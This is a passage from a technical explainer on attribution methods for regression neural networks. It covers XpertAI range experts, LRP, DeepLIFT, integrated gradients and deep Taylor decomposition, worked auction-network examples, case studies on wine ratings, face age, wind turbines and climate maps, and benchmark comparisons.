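q = Σₘ wₘzₘ.

To explain why a prediction is 60 and not 50, one gives the piece from 50 to 60 a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, so q = 10. In their tests, Letzgus and colleagues likewise gave a weight of 1 to every piece between the reference value and the prediction.

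The reference value should lie on a boundary between pieces. If it is 54 and the last piece covers 50 to 60, weighting that piece by 0.6 gives the correct total of 6. However, this is still scaling, though only within one piece, so the shares keep the proportions of the whole interval from 50 to 60.

Predictions below the reference value remain difficult to explain. If the prediction is 40 and the reference value is 50, the piece from 40 to 50 is 0, so the query is 0 instead of −10. For LRP, one could train the experts on a mirrored output such as 100 − y and reverse the signs of the shares.

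### Why stored explanations can answer many questions

Write Rᵢₘ for feature i's share of piece m. Many attribution methods are linear in the outputs, which means that feature i's share of a query is

Rᵢ = Σₘ wₘRᵢₘ.

*XpertAI* derives two propositions from this. The first is conservation: if the shares of every piece add up to that piece, the shares of any query add up to the query. The proof only changes the order of the sums:

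Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σₘ wₘ Σᵢ Rᵢₘ = Σₘ wₘzₘ = q.

The second is irrelevance: if a feature has a share of zero in every piece, it has a share of zero in every query, because

Rᵢ = Σₘ wₘ · 0 = 0.

Shifting fails this second test because it gave a score of −333.3 to an input that had no effect on the auction price. The propositions don't cover methods that turn scores into percentages, because percentages of different pieces can't simply be added.

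In the auction example with τ = 100, the price of 1,100 consists of 11 full pieces. Either bid alone would fill each of the nine pieces up to 900, so both bidders have a Shapley value of 50 for each of these pieces. Only the high bid reaches the last two pieces, so for each of them the high bidder's value is 100 and the low bidder's is 0. Adding the values for the six pieces above 500 gives the shares for a reference value of 500, which are 400 for the high bidder and 200 for the low bidder. For a reference value of 1,000, only the last piece counts, and the shares are 100 and 0. Adding all 11 pieces gives 650 and 450. These shares equal the clipped Shapley values from before, but the user now calculates the Shapley values of the pieces once and reuses them for each reference value.

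The stored shares form a table with a row for each feature and a column for each piece. For a photograph of 200 by 200 pixels and three experts, the table holds 120,000 scores. Each new prediction requires a new table, but changing the reference value only requires summing the stored shares again.

### Why clipping isn't enough for LRP

Some attribution methods can be applied directly once the output is clipped. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual input. A piece is constant wherever the prediction is outside its interval, so its gradient there is zero. Only the part of the path where the prediction is inside the interval contributes to that piece's attribution.

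The shares then add up to the change in the piece along the path. If the prediction is 55 at the start of the path and 60 at the end, the piece from 50 to 60 rises from 5 to 10, and its shares add up to 5. The conservation proposition applies only if the piece is zero at the start.

LRP follows the network's connections downwards from each piece, without evaluating the network at other inputs. Relevance from every piece therefore passes through the bottleneck at the output and then takes the same path. In the auction, the last piece has a relevance of 100, which LRP-γ splits into 61.9 and 38.1. This is the result of scaling.

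### Training a surrogate for each piece

For LRP, Letzgus and colleagues replace the connection from the hidden activations to the pieces with a trained surrogate. It takes the hidden activations of the original network and has one output sₘ for each expert. A fixed clipping step then gives the approximate piece

ẑₘ = min(max(sₘ, 0), τ).

Each expert has its own weights, so relevance from different pieces can take different paths.

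The training loss has three cases. If the true piece is 0, the loss is max(0, sₘ). If the true piece is between 0 and τ, the loss is |sₘ − zₘ|. If the true piece is τ, the loss is max(0, τ − sₘ). The surrogate therefore has to be accurate when the output is inside its interval, but otherwise only has to be on the correct side. The table gives examples for the piece from 50 to 60.

| Prediction | True piece | Surrogate output | Loss |
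|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 57 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 80 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

LRP also has to pass through the clipping step, which computes ρ(s) − ρ(s − τ) with two ReLU neurons. With s = 14 and τ = 10, the output is 14 − 4 = 10. If the propagation rule leaves out the bias of −τ, the neurons pass relevances of 14 and −4 to s, which correctly receives 10 in total. If the rule includes the bias, the second neuron instead passes −14 to s and 10 to the bias, so s receives a total of 0. Most of the pieces that explain a prediction have reached the limit τ, so this mistake would erase most of the explanation.

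A surrogate with accurate outputs may still rely on different features from the original model, as the house-price surrogate did when the number of rooms always matched the size. *XpertAI* therefore also trains the surrogate on data altered by randomly switching off hidden activations. For a house of 100 square metres and four rooms, switching off the rooms would lower the original model's predicted price by 400 but leave that surrogate's output unchanged, and this difference would increase the loss. This works only if the target is recalculated from the original model each time.

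The probability of switching off an activation varies between 0 and 1 because a Shapley value gives the same total weight to subsets of every size. A fixed probability of one half would train the surrogate mostly on subsets with about half of the neurons. If the two models agree on all subsets, their Shapley values agree too. But these are Shapley values for hidden neurons, so training can't separate two features that the lower layers have already merged into one neuron.

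Letzgus and colleagues also freeze the output bias, for the same reason as in retraining.

### Choosing the simplest expert that fits

An expert that is too flexible can overfit, so *XpertAI* recommends the least complex one that learns its piece well enough. The first to try is a linear expert without a bias, which was adequate for some of the small benchmark datasets. If it doesn't fit well enough, one gradually adds neurons and weakens the penalty on large weights.

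Letzgus and colleagues also got good results by copying the top layers of the original network and retraining them at a low learning rate, because the retrained model stays close to the original. On the tabular datasets, where the networks had 20 neurons in each hidden layer, they retrained the last two layers for each expert. If an expert needs a new layer, they suggest initializing its weights with the main directions in which the hidden activations vary within the expert's output range.

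A linear expert can't work in the auction network. For the piece from 1,000 to 1,100, its output should be at most 0 for bids of 400 and 300. Tripling both bids triples all the hidden activations, and so triples the output of a linear expert without a bias, which therefore stays at most 0. But the output for bids of 1,200 and 900 should be at least 100. A linear expert can work only if some hidden neurons already become active at different output levels.

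The next simplest expert has one ReLU neuron, and it fits perfectly. It copies the three output weights of ½ and has a bias of −1,000:

h = ρ(½a₁ + ½a₂ + ½a₃ − 1,000).

For every pair of bids, h is the part of the price above 1,000, so the loss is zero. Switching off activations keeps the loss at zero, and the output bias can stay frozen at zero. But this neuron is just another copy of the bottleneck. For bids of 1,100 and 900, LRP without biases assigns 90.9 to the sum neuron and 9.1 to the difference neuron, and the bidders again get 61.9 and 38.1.

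A different expert, with direct access to the bids, could first reduce each bid to the part above 1,000 and then take the higher of the two results. Its outputs would be the same, but LRP would give the bidders the correct 100 and 0. Both experts have the same loss, and following the advice to choose the simplest one would mean choosing the worse of them. Trained experts probably separate more than the single neuron does, since LRP scored higher with range experts than without them on all five benchmark datasets, but a low training loss isn't evidence that they do.

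Conservation now holds for the surrogate's output ẑₘ rather than for the true piece, so the sum of the shares isn't evidence either. If ẑₘ is 9.6 where the piece is 10, the shares add up to 9.6. Errors from several pieces may accumulate or cancel. Because the original model is available, it is easy to compare each ẑₘ with its piece before reading the explanation.

*XpertAI* suggests a hybrid that might not need a surrogate. It would perturb the hidden neurons to explain the piece in terms of them, and use LRP only for the layers below. The auction network is small enough to work this out by hand. The sum neuron alone produces a price of 1,000 and the difference neuron alone produces 100, so neither produces any output above 1,000 without the other. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 50 for the piece above 1,000, and LRP-γ then gives the bidders 92.8 and 7.2, the same as flooding. For a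 reference value of 900, the correct shares are 200 and 0. The hybrid gives 147.8 and 52.2, which is better than the 123.7 and 76.3 from scaling but worse than the 185.5 and 14.5 from flooding. In a network with hundreds of hidden neurons, one would have to estimate the Shapley values from a sample of subsets.

### How range experts relate to the earlier methods

*XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression* (Letzgus, 2024) presents XpertAI as an extension of retraining and restructuring that also shows how the two relate.

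Training several experts amounts to retraining for several reference values at once, but treats examples far from the reference differently. Retraining with a narrow band drops those examples, whereas the three-part loss keeps them and only requires their predictions to fall on the correct side, so every expert can learn from the whole dataset.

A linear expert connects the method to restructuring. Suppose hidden neuron j has an activation aⱼ, an output weight wⱼ in the original network and a weight vⱼ in the expert. If the clipping has no effect, the neuron's relevance is vⱼaⱼ, whereas restructuring would leave it with wⱼ(aⱼ − ãⱼ). The two are equal if

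ãⱼ = (1 − vⱼ/wⱼ) · aⱼ.

The expert therefore has the same effect as subtracting a fraction of each activation, where training determines the fraction for each neuron. Scaling uses one fraction for all neurons, and flooding derives the fractions from a single example. A trained expert can account for which neurons change within its output range across the whole dataset, so it doesn't have to assume that large activations are coarse effects.

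Users still have to choose the ranges. Letzgus and colleagues recommend using at least one expert for each output region in which the model behaves differently. These regions may be known in advance or visible in plots of activations against outputs. Narrower ranges allow more precise questions but contain fewer examples.

### Digits on a scale

A first case study used handwritten fours, fives and sixes from the MNIST dataset. An algorithm arranged the images on a scale from 0 to 1, placing similar ones close together. Each digit took up about a third of the scale, and the order within each third followed the digit's rotation. The researchers trained a network to predict an image's position and gave it one expert for each digit.

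The experts' average maps showed the role of rotation for the fives and sixes, which standard LRP didn't. Strokes that leaned to the right had negative relevance, consistent with their lower position on the scale. As expected, the explanation of the fours hardly changed, because the lowest piece also starts at zero.

### What distinguishes an excellent wine

After cleaning, the wine study's dataset contained about 1,700 Spanish red wines. A small network predicted each wine's average rating from features such as price, year, body, acidity, grape and region, and explained about 70% of the variation in the ratings. Letzgus and colleagues defined good wines as the top 10% of the model's output range and excellent wines as the top 1.5%. They divided the scale into three ranges and used integrated gradients.

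Without range experts, price was by far the most important reason for an excellent rating. With them, price was the most important feature only in the lowest range, which compares an excellent wine with a poor one. It mattered much less in the middle range. When an excellent wine was compared with good ones, price hardly mattered, and the other quality criteria together were much more important.

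Letzgus and colleagues conclude that a buyer should avoid cheap wines to get a decent one, but should ask a wine seller to find an excellent one. The evidence does not fully support the advice about cheap wines, because the attributions show how the model uses price to predict ratings, and a higher price may accompany better wines or influence the people who rate them. The group of excellent wines may also be small, with only about 25 wines if the 1.5% refers to the number of wines.

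The finding that the explanation itself changes is more secure, because integrated gradients needs only the clipped pieces. In principle, the result therefore doesn't depend on a surrogate model, which might arrive at its predictions differently.

### The mouth in old faces

For the face-age network, *XpertAI* used LRP and three experts, each covering 38.5 years. It averaged the heatmaps of people with a predicted age above 77, where the third range begins. A predicted age of 80 splits into 38.5, 38.5 and 3 years, so the top range contributes less than 4% of the prediction. Standard LRP explains all 80 years at once and could easily hide a pattern specific to the last three.

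The map for the youngest range was mostly positive. The map relative to 77 was more detailed, and its positive relevance was around the eyes, which agrees with the flooding heatmaps for the 96-year-old. Unlike standard LRP, it also showed negative relevance around the mouth, especially on the lips and teeth, which seemed to lower the model's age predictions for these people.

To test this, the researchers replaced the mouth in each photograph with that of the younger average face, as they had done with the eyes. The younger eyes had lowered the predicted age, but the younger mouth raised it for many of the people. This is good evidence for the negative relevance because the test used the original network, not the surrogate.

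The agreement is only in sign. The test measured changes in the whole predicted age, not in the part above 77, and for some people the prediction didn't rise. An average mouth is also smoother than a real one and may not match the surrounding skin, which could have affected the prediction.

### Losses of a wind turbine

The turbine study is the most informative of the case studies because the correct attributions were known. *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models* (Letzgus and Müller, 2023) had already proposed explanation methods for checking networks that predict a turbine's power from ambient conditions. *XpertAI* used two years of data, about 50,000 ten-minute averages, from a 2-megawatt turbine on the Iberian peninsula. A small network predicted the power from wind speed, air density and turbulence, with a typical error of less than 36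 kilowatts.

The researchers then simulated a fault called yaw misalignment, in which the rotor doesn't face the wind directly. They added random misalignments of up to 15° to the data and multiplied the power by the cube of the angle's cosine wherever the wind speed was below the level at which the turbine reaches full power. At 15° this factor is 0.901, so a turbine that should produce 1,000 kilowatts loses 99. At 5° it loses about 11. A good explanation should assign exactly this loss to the misalignment, as a negative share.

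Standard LRP systematically overstated the turbine's losses. Letzgus and colleagues attribute this to standard LRP measuring from zero, which includes effects from outside the current operating region. With three experts for the different operating regions, the attributions were much closer to the true losses on average. Overstated losses could lead an operator to pay for a repair that isn't worthwhile.

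The low prediction error wouldn't have revealed this problem. Higgs and colleagues derived correct attributions for the Lorenz-63 system from its equations, and found that a network's attributions can be furthest from them where its forecasts are best. Checking attributions against a known loss is more direct. However, this loss was simulated with one simple formula, whereas misalignment on a real turbine may occur together with other faults or with certain wind conditions. The turbine study doesn't show how well the method would separate these.

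### Uses since then

*XpertAI* won the best paper award at the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Istanbul in July 2025, according to *XAI 2025* from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD. The code is public, but other groups do not appear to have published applications of range experts, so the evidence for them comes from their developers. Letzgus's thesis continues the study above by using explanations with a suitable reference value for turbine monitoring. His newer work may also be listed under Simon Leszek, which is now his name according to TU Berlin's *Dr. Simon Leszek (ne Letzgus)*. His current projects are in industrial manufacturing and deep brain stimulation.

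## Measuring from a reference input instead of a reference output

All the methods so far start from a reference value and don't specify which input would produce it. Another approach is to start from a reference input. To explain why the model predicts a price of 1,200 for a house, one picks a second house x̃ with a predicted price of 1,000 and attributes the extra 200 to the differences between the two houses. This requires no clipping, rewriting or retraining, but it does require choosing the second house.

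### Propagating differences in activation

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, apply this idea layer by layer. Their method is called DeepLIFT, and with its basic rule, the Rescale rule, it has four steps:

1. Run x̃ through the network and record every activation. These are the reference activations, which now come from an actual input and not from a formula such as flooding.
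2. Run the input x through the network and note how far each activation differs from its reference.
3. Give the output neuron a relevance of f(x) − f(x̃).
4. Pass relevance down in proportion to the change that each neuron below contributed.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the last step in the same form as LRP:

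Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ − z̃ⱼₖ) / (zₖ − z̃ₖ) · Rₖ,

where the tilde marks values at the reference input. The bias of neuron k is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the divisor. The fractions therefore add up to one, and the shares of the input features add up to f(x) − f(x̃). If zₖ barely changes, the divisor is close to zero, and Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient of the neuron's output instead of the ratio of differences.

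For bids of 1,100 and 900 and reference bids of 1,000 and 900, the sum neuron rises from 1,900 to 2,000 and the difference neuron from 100 to 200. Each neuron has a relevance of 50. Rescale divides this relevance according to the changes in the bids. Only the first bid has changed, so it receives all 100 and the second receives 0. Flooding used the same reference activations but gave 92.8 and 7.2, because LRP then divided the relevance according to the full bids.

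Reference bids of 900 and 1,000 also sell the item for 1,000, but they give a different result:

| Neuron | Activation at the reference bids | Activation at the actual bids | Relevance | High bidder | Low bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,900 | 2,000 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Difference | 0 | 200 | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Reversed difference | 100 | 0 | −50 | −33.3 | −16.7 |
| Total | | | 100 | 133.3 | −33.3 |

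In the second row, for example, the neuron's weighted input rises by 300, from −100 to 200. The first bid rises by 200 and the second falls by 100, so they share the relevance of 100 in a ratio of two to one.

Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP-ε gives the same shares as DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference input if the network has no biases and its activation functions output zero at zero, as ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent do. An all-zero input then leaves every neuron at zero, so each neuron's difference from its reference value equals its activation. The auction network meets both conditions, and both methods give 1,100 and 0 (with a negligible ε).

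LRP-0 and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are no longer equivalent when neurons have biases. For example, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −10 and an input of 12 outputs 2. LRP-0 with the bias included assigns 12 to the input and −10 to the bias, while Rescale, measured from an input of zero, assigns 2 to the input and nothing to the bias. DeepLIFT never assigns relevance to a bias, so it avoids the unexplained terms that were a problem in the rewritten networks.

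The result of 1,100 and 0 is still far from the Shapley values of 650 and 450. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same weakness for the minimum of two numbers, where Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller one. Their second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and averages the effect of each with and without the other. In the auction, with reference bids of zero, RevealCancel gives exactly 650 and 450.

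### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, ignores the hidden layers. It moves in a straight line from x̃ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̃ + α(x − x̃)) dα.

These shares also add up to f(x) − f(x̃). In practice one replaces the integral with a sum, which according to the paper takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

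The auction example can be calculated by hand, because the gradient is 1 for the higher bid and 0 for the other. With reference bids of 1,000 and 900, the first bid is higher along the whole path, so it gets 100 · 1 = 100 and the second gets 0. With reference bids of 900 and 1,000, the bids along the path are 900 + 200α and 1,000 − 100α, which are equal at α = 1/3. The second bid is higher for the first third of the path and gets −100 · 1/3 = −33.3, while the first is higher for the remaining two thirds and gets 200 · 2/3 = 133.3.

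Rescale gave the same numbers as integrated gradients, and it always does in a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a linear output. In deeper networks it only approximates integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues found the approximation good in most of their tests, but not in recurrent networks that multiply activations. Their example is ρ(x₁ − 1) · ρ(x₂), where ρ is the ReLU function. This function rises from 0 at an input of zeros to 1 at x = (2, 1). Rescale with the ordinary derivative for the product gives each feature a share of 1, so the shares sum to 2 instead of 1. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25. Transformers multiply activations too, so an unmodified Rescale rule is risky there.

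Integrated gradients also has implementation invariance because it uses only the function's gradient. Splitting the sum neuron, which made the flooded shares worse, therefore can't change its attributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also argued that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later papers, including one they co-wrote, gave counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They derive the method from four different sets of axioms. These axioms constrain how to attribute a difference once x̃ is given, but they don't determine x̃.

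### Many reference inputs for one reference value

All five pairs of bids in this table sell the item for 1,000. The high bidder's share comes first.

| Reference bids | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 900 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| 1,000 and 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| 900 and 1,000 | 133.3, −33.3 | 150, −50 |
| 0 and 1,000 | 183.3, −83.3 | 150, −50 |

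The negative shares are correct relative to an auction in which the second person bid 1,000, though the seller didn't ask for that comparison. The second person now bids 100 less, which on its own would have lowered the price.

One remedy is to take the nearest input that has the reference output. In the auction this is 1,000 and 900, at a distance of 100, and it gives the shares the seller wants. In a real network, finding such an input takes an iterative search. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* warns that this search is slow for models that need a lot of computation, and that it may fail because the problem need not be convex. Tiny changes to an input can also greatly change a network's output, so the nearest input may differ from the original by too little to interpret. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) repeat this older objection to the direct approach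 in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. For example, a photograph for which the model predicts an age 40 years lower might look the same to us.

Which input is nearest also depends on the units. The linear house model adds 8 per square metre and 100 per room. For the house of 100 square metres and three rooms, the nearest input priced at 1,000 has 99.8 square metres and 1.01 rooms, so size gets 1.3 of the 200 difference in price and rooms get 198.7. If the model measured size in hundreds of square metres, the nearest input would have 75.4 square metres and 2.97 rooms, and the shares would be 196.9 and 3.1. Standardizing the features removes the dependence on units, but it is also a choice of how to measure distance.

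A second remedy, suggested by Letzgus and colleagues, is to average the explanations over many reference inputs. Averaging over the two earlier references gives 116.7 and −16.7, so some of the bias remains. With 100 reference inputs, integrated gradients would need 2,000 to 30,000 gradient calculations for one explanation, whereas DeepLIFT would need about 100 backward passes.

With several reference inputs, one has to compute the shares from each input and then average the shares, not the inputs. The average of the bids (1,000, 900) and (900, 1,000) is (950, 950), which sells for 950, so explaining from that averaged input would leave 150 to divide. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over a set of reference inputs, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* points out that the result explains the difference from the mean output over that set. With a random sample of houses,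 the result would therefore explain why the price differs from the average price. To explain a difference from 1,000, the sample should contain only houses priced at about 1,000.

The third option is to use a real example whose predicted output is close to the reference value. Unlike a house with 1.01 rooms, such an example exists, and it can be found by searching the data. However, if the closest match has a predicted price of 1,010, the shares add up to 190 instead of 200. The user also needs access to the data, and the explanation depends on the peculiarities of the chosen example. With integrated gradients, the path between two real examples may also pass through inputs unlike any in the data. For example, the midpoint between two photographs of faces looks like a double exposure, and the network's gradient there counts as much as anywhere else on the path.

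### Two questions that sound alike

The question "why not 1,000?" fixes a reference output but leaves the input open, whereas "why not this particular house?" fixes a reference input, which also determines the output.

Sellers with a reserve price, buyers with a budget and operators with a target output presumably ask the first question, because they have a number in mind but no second case. An owner whose neighbour's house is worth 1,000 asks the second, as does a doctor comparing a patient's scan with last year's or an engineer comparing a turbine with the identical one beside it. These users already have a reference input, so they don't have to choose among many, and DeepLIFT or integrated gradients directly explains the difference they ask about. Anyone who chooses x̃ for the first group replaces their question with the second, perhaps without telling them. A simple way to tell which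 question a user is asking is to offer another input with the same output. If the user doesn't care which of the two serves as the reference, the question is about the value.

### A separate reference point for every neuron

In DeepLIFT, all reference activations come from one input. Deep Taylor decomposition instead gives each neuron its own reference point. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* proposed this method as a theoretical basis for LRP.

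It starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point x̃ by a linear one:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃).

If x̃ is a root point, the terms of the sum are the attributions. The paper tried this on a network with 400 hidden neurons, trained to output 100 if a picture contained a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise. Expanding the whole network around a nearby point with a much lower output lost a large fraction of the relevance. The paper therefore expands each neuron's relevance separately, in terms of the activations just below it, where roots are easy to find. Moving these activations along a direction v until the neuron's output is zero gives a root. Activation j then receives a share of the relevance proportional to wⱼₖvⱼ, and each direction corresponds to a propagation rule.

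The first section described LRP-0 and LRP-α1β0 as movements of this kind. Moving in the direction of the weights leads to the nearest root and gives another rule, the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. If the contributions of 6, 2 and −4 in that section came from activations of 3, 1 and 2 with weights of 2, 2 and −2, this rule would give each activation a relevance of 1.33, whatever the activation's size.

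For pixels, whose values have a lower and an upper limit, the paper derives another rule that measures each pixel from one of these limits, depending on the sign of its weight. This rule can give relevance to a black pixel, so it might have helped with the dark fluid-filled spaces in the brain scans, where LRP assigned no relevance to voxels of zero intensity.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses this reading to assign an implicit reference of zero to LRP-0 and gradient times input, and a root point to LRP-α1β0 and related rules. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) identifies the choice of root point and the treatment of biases as the framework's two core design decisions.

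### The case against deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory doesn't justify the rules. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that going layer by layer doesn't enlarge these regions. The permitted root points therefore fall into two cases:

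- If the root points stay constant as the input moves slightly, the attributions reduce to the gradient times (x − x̃), although the theory promised something more stable than the gradient.
- If the root points move with the input, the attributions also depend on how they move. The theory doesn't restrict this, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

They also tested where root points fall under the usual rules, using a small, untrained three-layer network and 1,000 random inputs. Under every rule, some root points lay outside the input's region. Some had exactly the same network output as the input, so they couldn't explain that output. An untrained network is enough to refute a general claim, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

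A second dispute matters more for regression. Sixt and colleagues showed in 2020 that LRP-α1β0 can produce nearly the same map whatever the upper layers compute, because repeatedly applying its positive fractions removes everything except the overall scale. Arras and colleagues (2022) found that this rule located the right objects in pictures of coloured shapes, and suggested that the problem might appear only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 maps. The maps looked the same whether they were computed for the right answer or a wrong one. They changed with the question, but Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the way the network feeds the question into its intermediate layers.

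If the upper layers affect only the scale of the explanation, a reference value inserted there can only rescale it. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that the maps respond to the output again when LRP-0 is used for the fully connected layers and LRP-α1β0 only for the convolutional ones. But they say the convolutional part of the map stays fixed, and the upper layers can only strengthen or weaken it in each cell of a grid as coarse as the last convolutional layer. The face-age heatmaps used almost this combination of rules. By this argument, the reference value could move relevance from the mouth to the eyes but couldn't change the details within a cell.

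The criticism leaves LRP without a proof that its rules are right, but LRP never depended on one. Bach and colleagues defined it by conservation alone, and users can still test a rule empirically. The criticism also doesn't apply to DeepLIFT, which uses actual differences instead of a local expansion, so its contributions add up exactly to the change in output for any reference input.

### Climate maps explained from four references

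Geoscientists have studied the choice of reference input most directly. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network on 70 of 80 climate simulations covering the years 1850 to 2100. The network took one year's map of surface air temperature from a single simulation, with 10,512 grid points, and predicted that year's global mean temperature averaged over all simulations. It therefore had to recognise lasting warming and ignore natural fluctuations. It had two hidden layers of eight and five neurons, and its mean absolute error on the other ten simulations was about 0.068 °C.

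They explained one prediction, 15.4 °C for 2022, with integrated gradients and Deep SHAP from four reference maps.

| Reference map | Network output | Amount to explain | Main regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
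| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean and North Pacific |

With zero as the reference, the explanation is mainly that the tropics and subtropics are warm. The Himalayas hardly matter in that explanation, but they are among the most important regions when the reference is the nineteenth-century climate. The polar regions contribute little to the nineteenth-century comparison despite their strong warming, and Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that large natural fluctuations make them unreliable predictors.

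The 2025 map comes from a single simulated year with a strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific, so the two maps differ greatly there. The attributions didn't highlight the region, which suggests that the network had learned to disregard such fluctuations. If it hadn't, the explanation would have attributed part of the output difference to El Niño, even for someone who only wanted to know "why not 15.7?"

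The two methods gave almost identical maps from the same reference, so here the reference mattered far more than the method. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this agreement to the small network and the nearly linear task, and they explain only one prediction, so the agreement may not hold for larger models. They advise stating the reference input and using the same one when comparing methods, because a difference between the questions asked can otherwise look like a disagreement between the methods. They also warn that LRP measures from zero unless it is modified as Letzgus and colleagues propose.

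Higgs and colleagues build this distinction into their evaluation by deriving separate correct answers from the Lorenz-63 equations for methods with a built-in reference and for methods whose users choose one. They conclude that the two families address different questions. In their review of geoscientific regression, they list the choice of reference and strongly correlated inputs among the things that can distort the size or direction of an attribution. The two problems can occur together. For example, replacing one grid point's temperature with its 1850 value while its neighbours stay at 2022 levels produces a map unlike any the network was trained on.

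## How the approaches perform in tests

The auction calculations used a small hand-built network. Letzgus and colleagues compared restructuring and retraining with shifting and scaling in trained networks, using five datasets with 4 to 13 features. With so few features, exact Shapley values are practical to compute and can serve as the correct answer. Thirteen features have 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets, so each explanation takes about that many evaluations of the network.

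### Five small datasets

In the *max* dataset, the output is the largest of eight random numbers. The *linear* dataset has eight features, four of which affect the output, and in *friedman* the output is a nonlinear function of four features. The other two datasets contain real data. *Diabetes* records the progress of the disease in 442 patients, with 10 features for each patient, and *boston* has 506 housing values, with 13 features for each.

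For each dataset, the researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and a linear output. They used LRP-γ with the same settings as in the auction calculations (2.5 and 0) and ran every experiment ten times. The networks explained more than 90% of the variation in the outputs. The *diabetes* network has about 3,000 parameters, or seven per patient, so part of its fit may be memorisation.

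The three reference values for each dataset were

ỹ = q · f_max + (1 − q) · f(0), with q = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75,

where f_max is the largest output and f(0) is the output for an input of zeros. The researchers had standardised the features, so an input of zeros is a case with an average value for every feature. If a house with average features were priced at 600 and the most expensive house at 1,400, the reference values would be 800, 1,000 and 1,200.

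The error is the mean squared difference between the attributions and the clipped Shapley values, divided by the same quantity for random attributions with the correct sum. An error of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 is no better than random. The table shows 8 of the 15 combinations of dataset and reference value, and the last row averages all 15.

| Dataset | q | Scaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
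|---|---|---|---|---|
| *max* | 0.5 | 0.260 ± 0.017 | 0.204 ± 0.015 | 0.210 ± 0.017 |
| *linear* | 0.5 | 0.341 ± 0.049 | 0.245 ± 0.037 | 0.267 ± 0.054 |
| *friedman* | 0.5 | 0.219 ± 0.044 | 0.153 ± 0.042 | 0.124 ± 0.040 |
| *friedman* | 0.75 | 0.271 ± 0.121 | 0.172 ± 0.105 | 0.202 ± 0.052 |
| *diabetes* | 0.5 | 0.344 ± 0.082 | 0.284 ± 0.075 | 0.278 ± 0.048 |
| *boston* | 0.25 | 0.359 ± 0.029 | 0.355 ± 0.043 | 0.278 ± 0.032 |
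| *boston* | 0.5 | 0.382 ± 0.041 | 0.332 ± 0.044 | 0.266 ± 0.048 |
| *boston* | 0.75 | 0.829 ± 0.098 | 0.824 ± 0.123 | 0.615 ± 0.133 |
| Mean of all 15 | | 0.355 | 0.302 | 0.277 |

Restructuring and retraining both had a lower mean error than scaling in all 15 combinations. Letzgus and colleagues report that restructuring reduced the error by more than 22% overall and retraining by 17%. These figures match the average of the 15 percentage reductions. Averaging the errors before calculating the reductions gives 22% and 15%. The figure for retraining is lower because retraining hardly helped on *boston* with the highest reference value, where the errors were largest.

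These are squared errors, so a 22% reduction corresponds to a typical error about 12% lower. Likewise, an average of 0.277 means the restructured attributions were still off by roughly half as much as random ones.

Restructuring did best on average, but retraining had the lower mean in 6 of the 15 combinations: *max* and *linear* with the two lower reference values, and *friedman* and *diabetes* with the highest. The error bars of the two methods overlap everywhere except on *boston* with the lowest reference value, so the benchmark gives only weak grounds for preferring restructuring on accuracy. A stronger reason to prefer restructuring is that it needs no training.

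The error bars of restructuring and scaling also overlap in 10 of the 15 combinations, but the same method has the lower mean in all 15, which is unlikely to be luck. If both methods explained the same ten networks, differences between those networks would widen both error bars without affecting the comparison. A paired comparison would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report one.

Shifting did far worse, with errors up to 47 times those of random attributions. As the reference value approaches the prediction, there is a smaller difference to divide among the features, so random attributions and their errors shrink. Shifting subtracts equal amounts from features that contributed unequally, and the resulting errors don't shrink in this way.

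### Why the gain is smaller than in the auction

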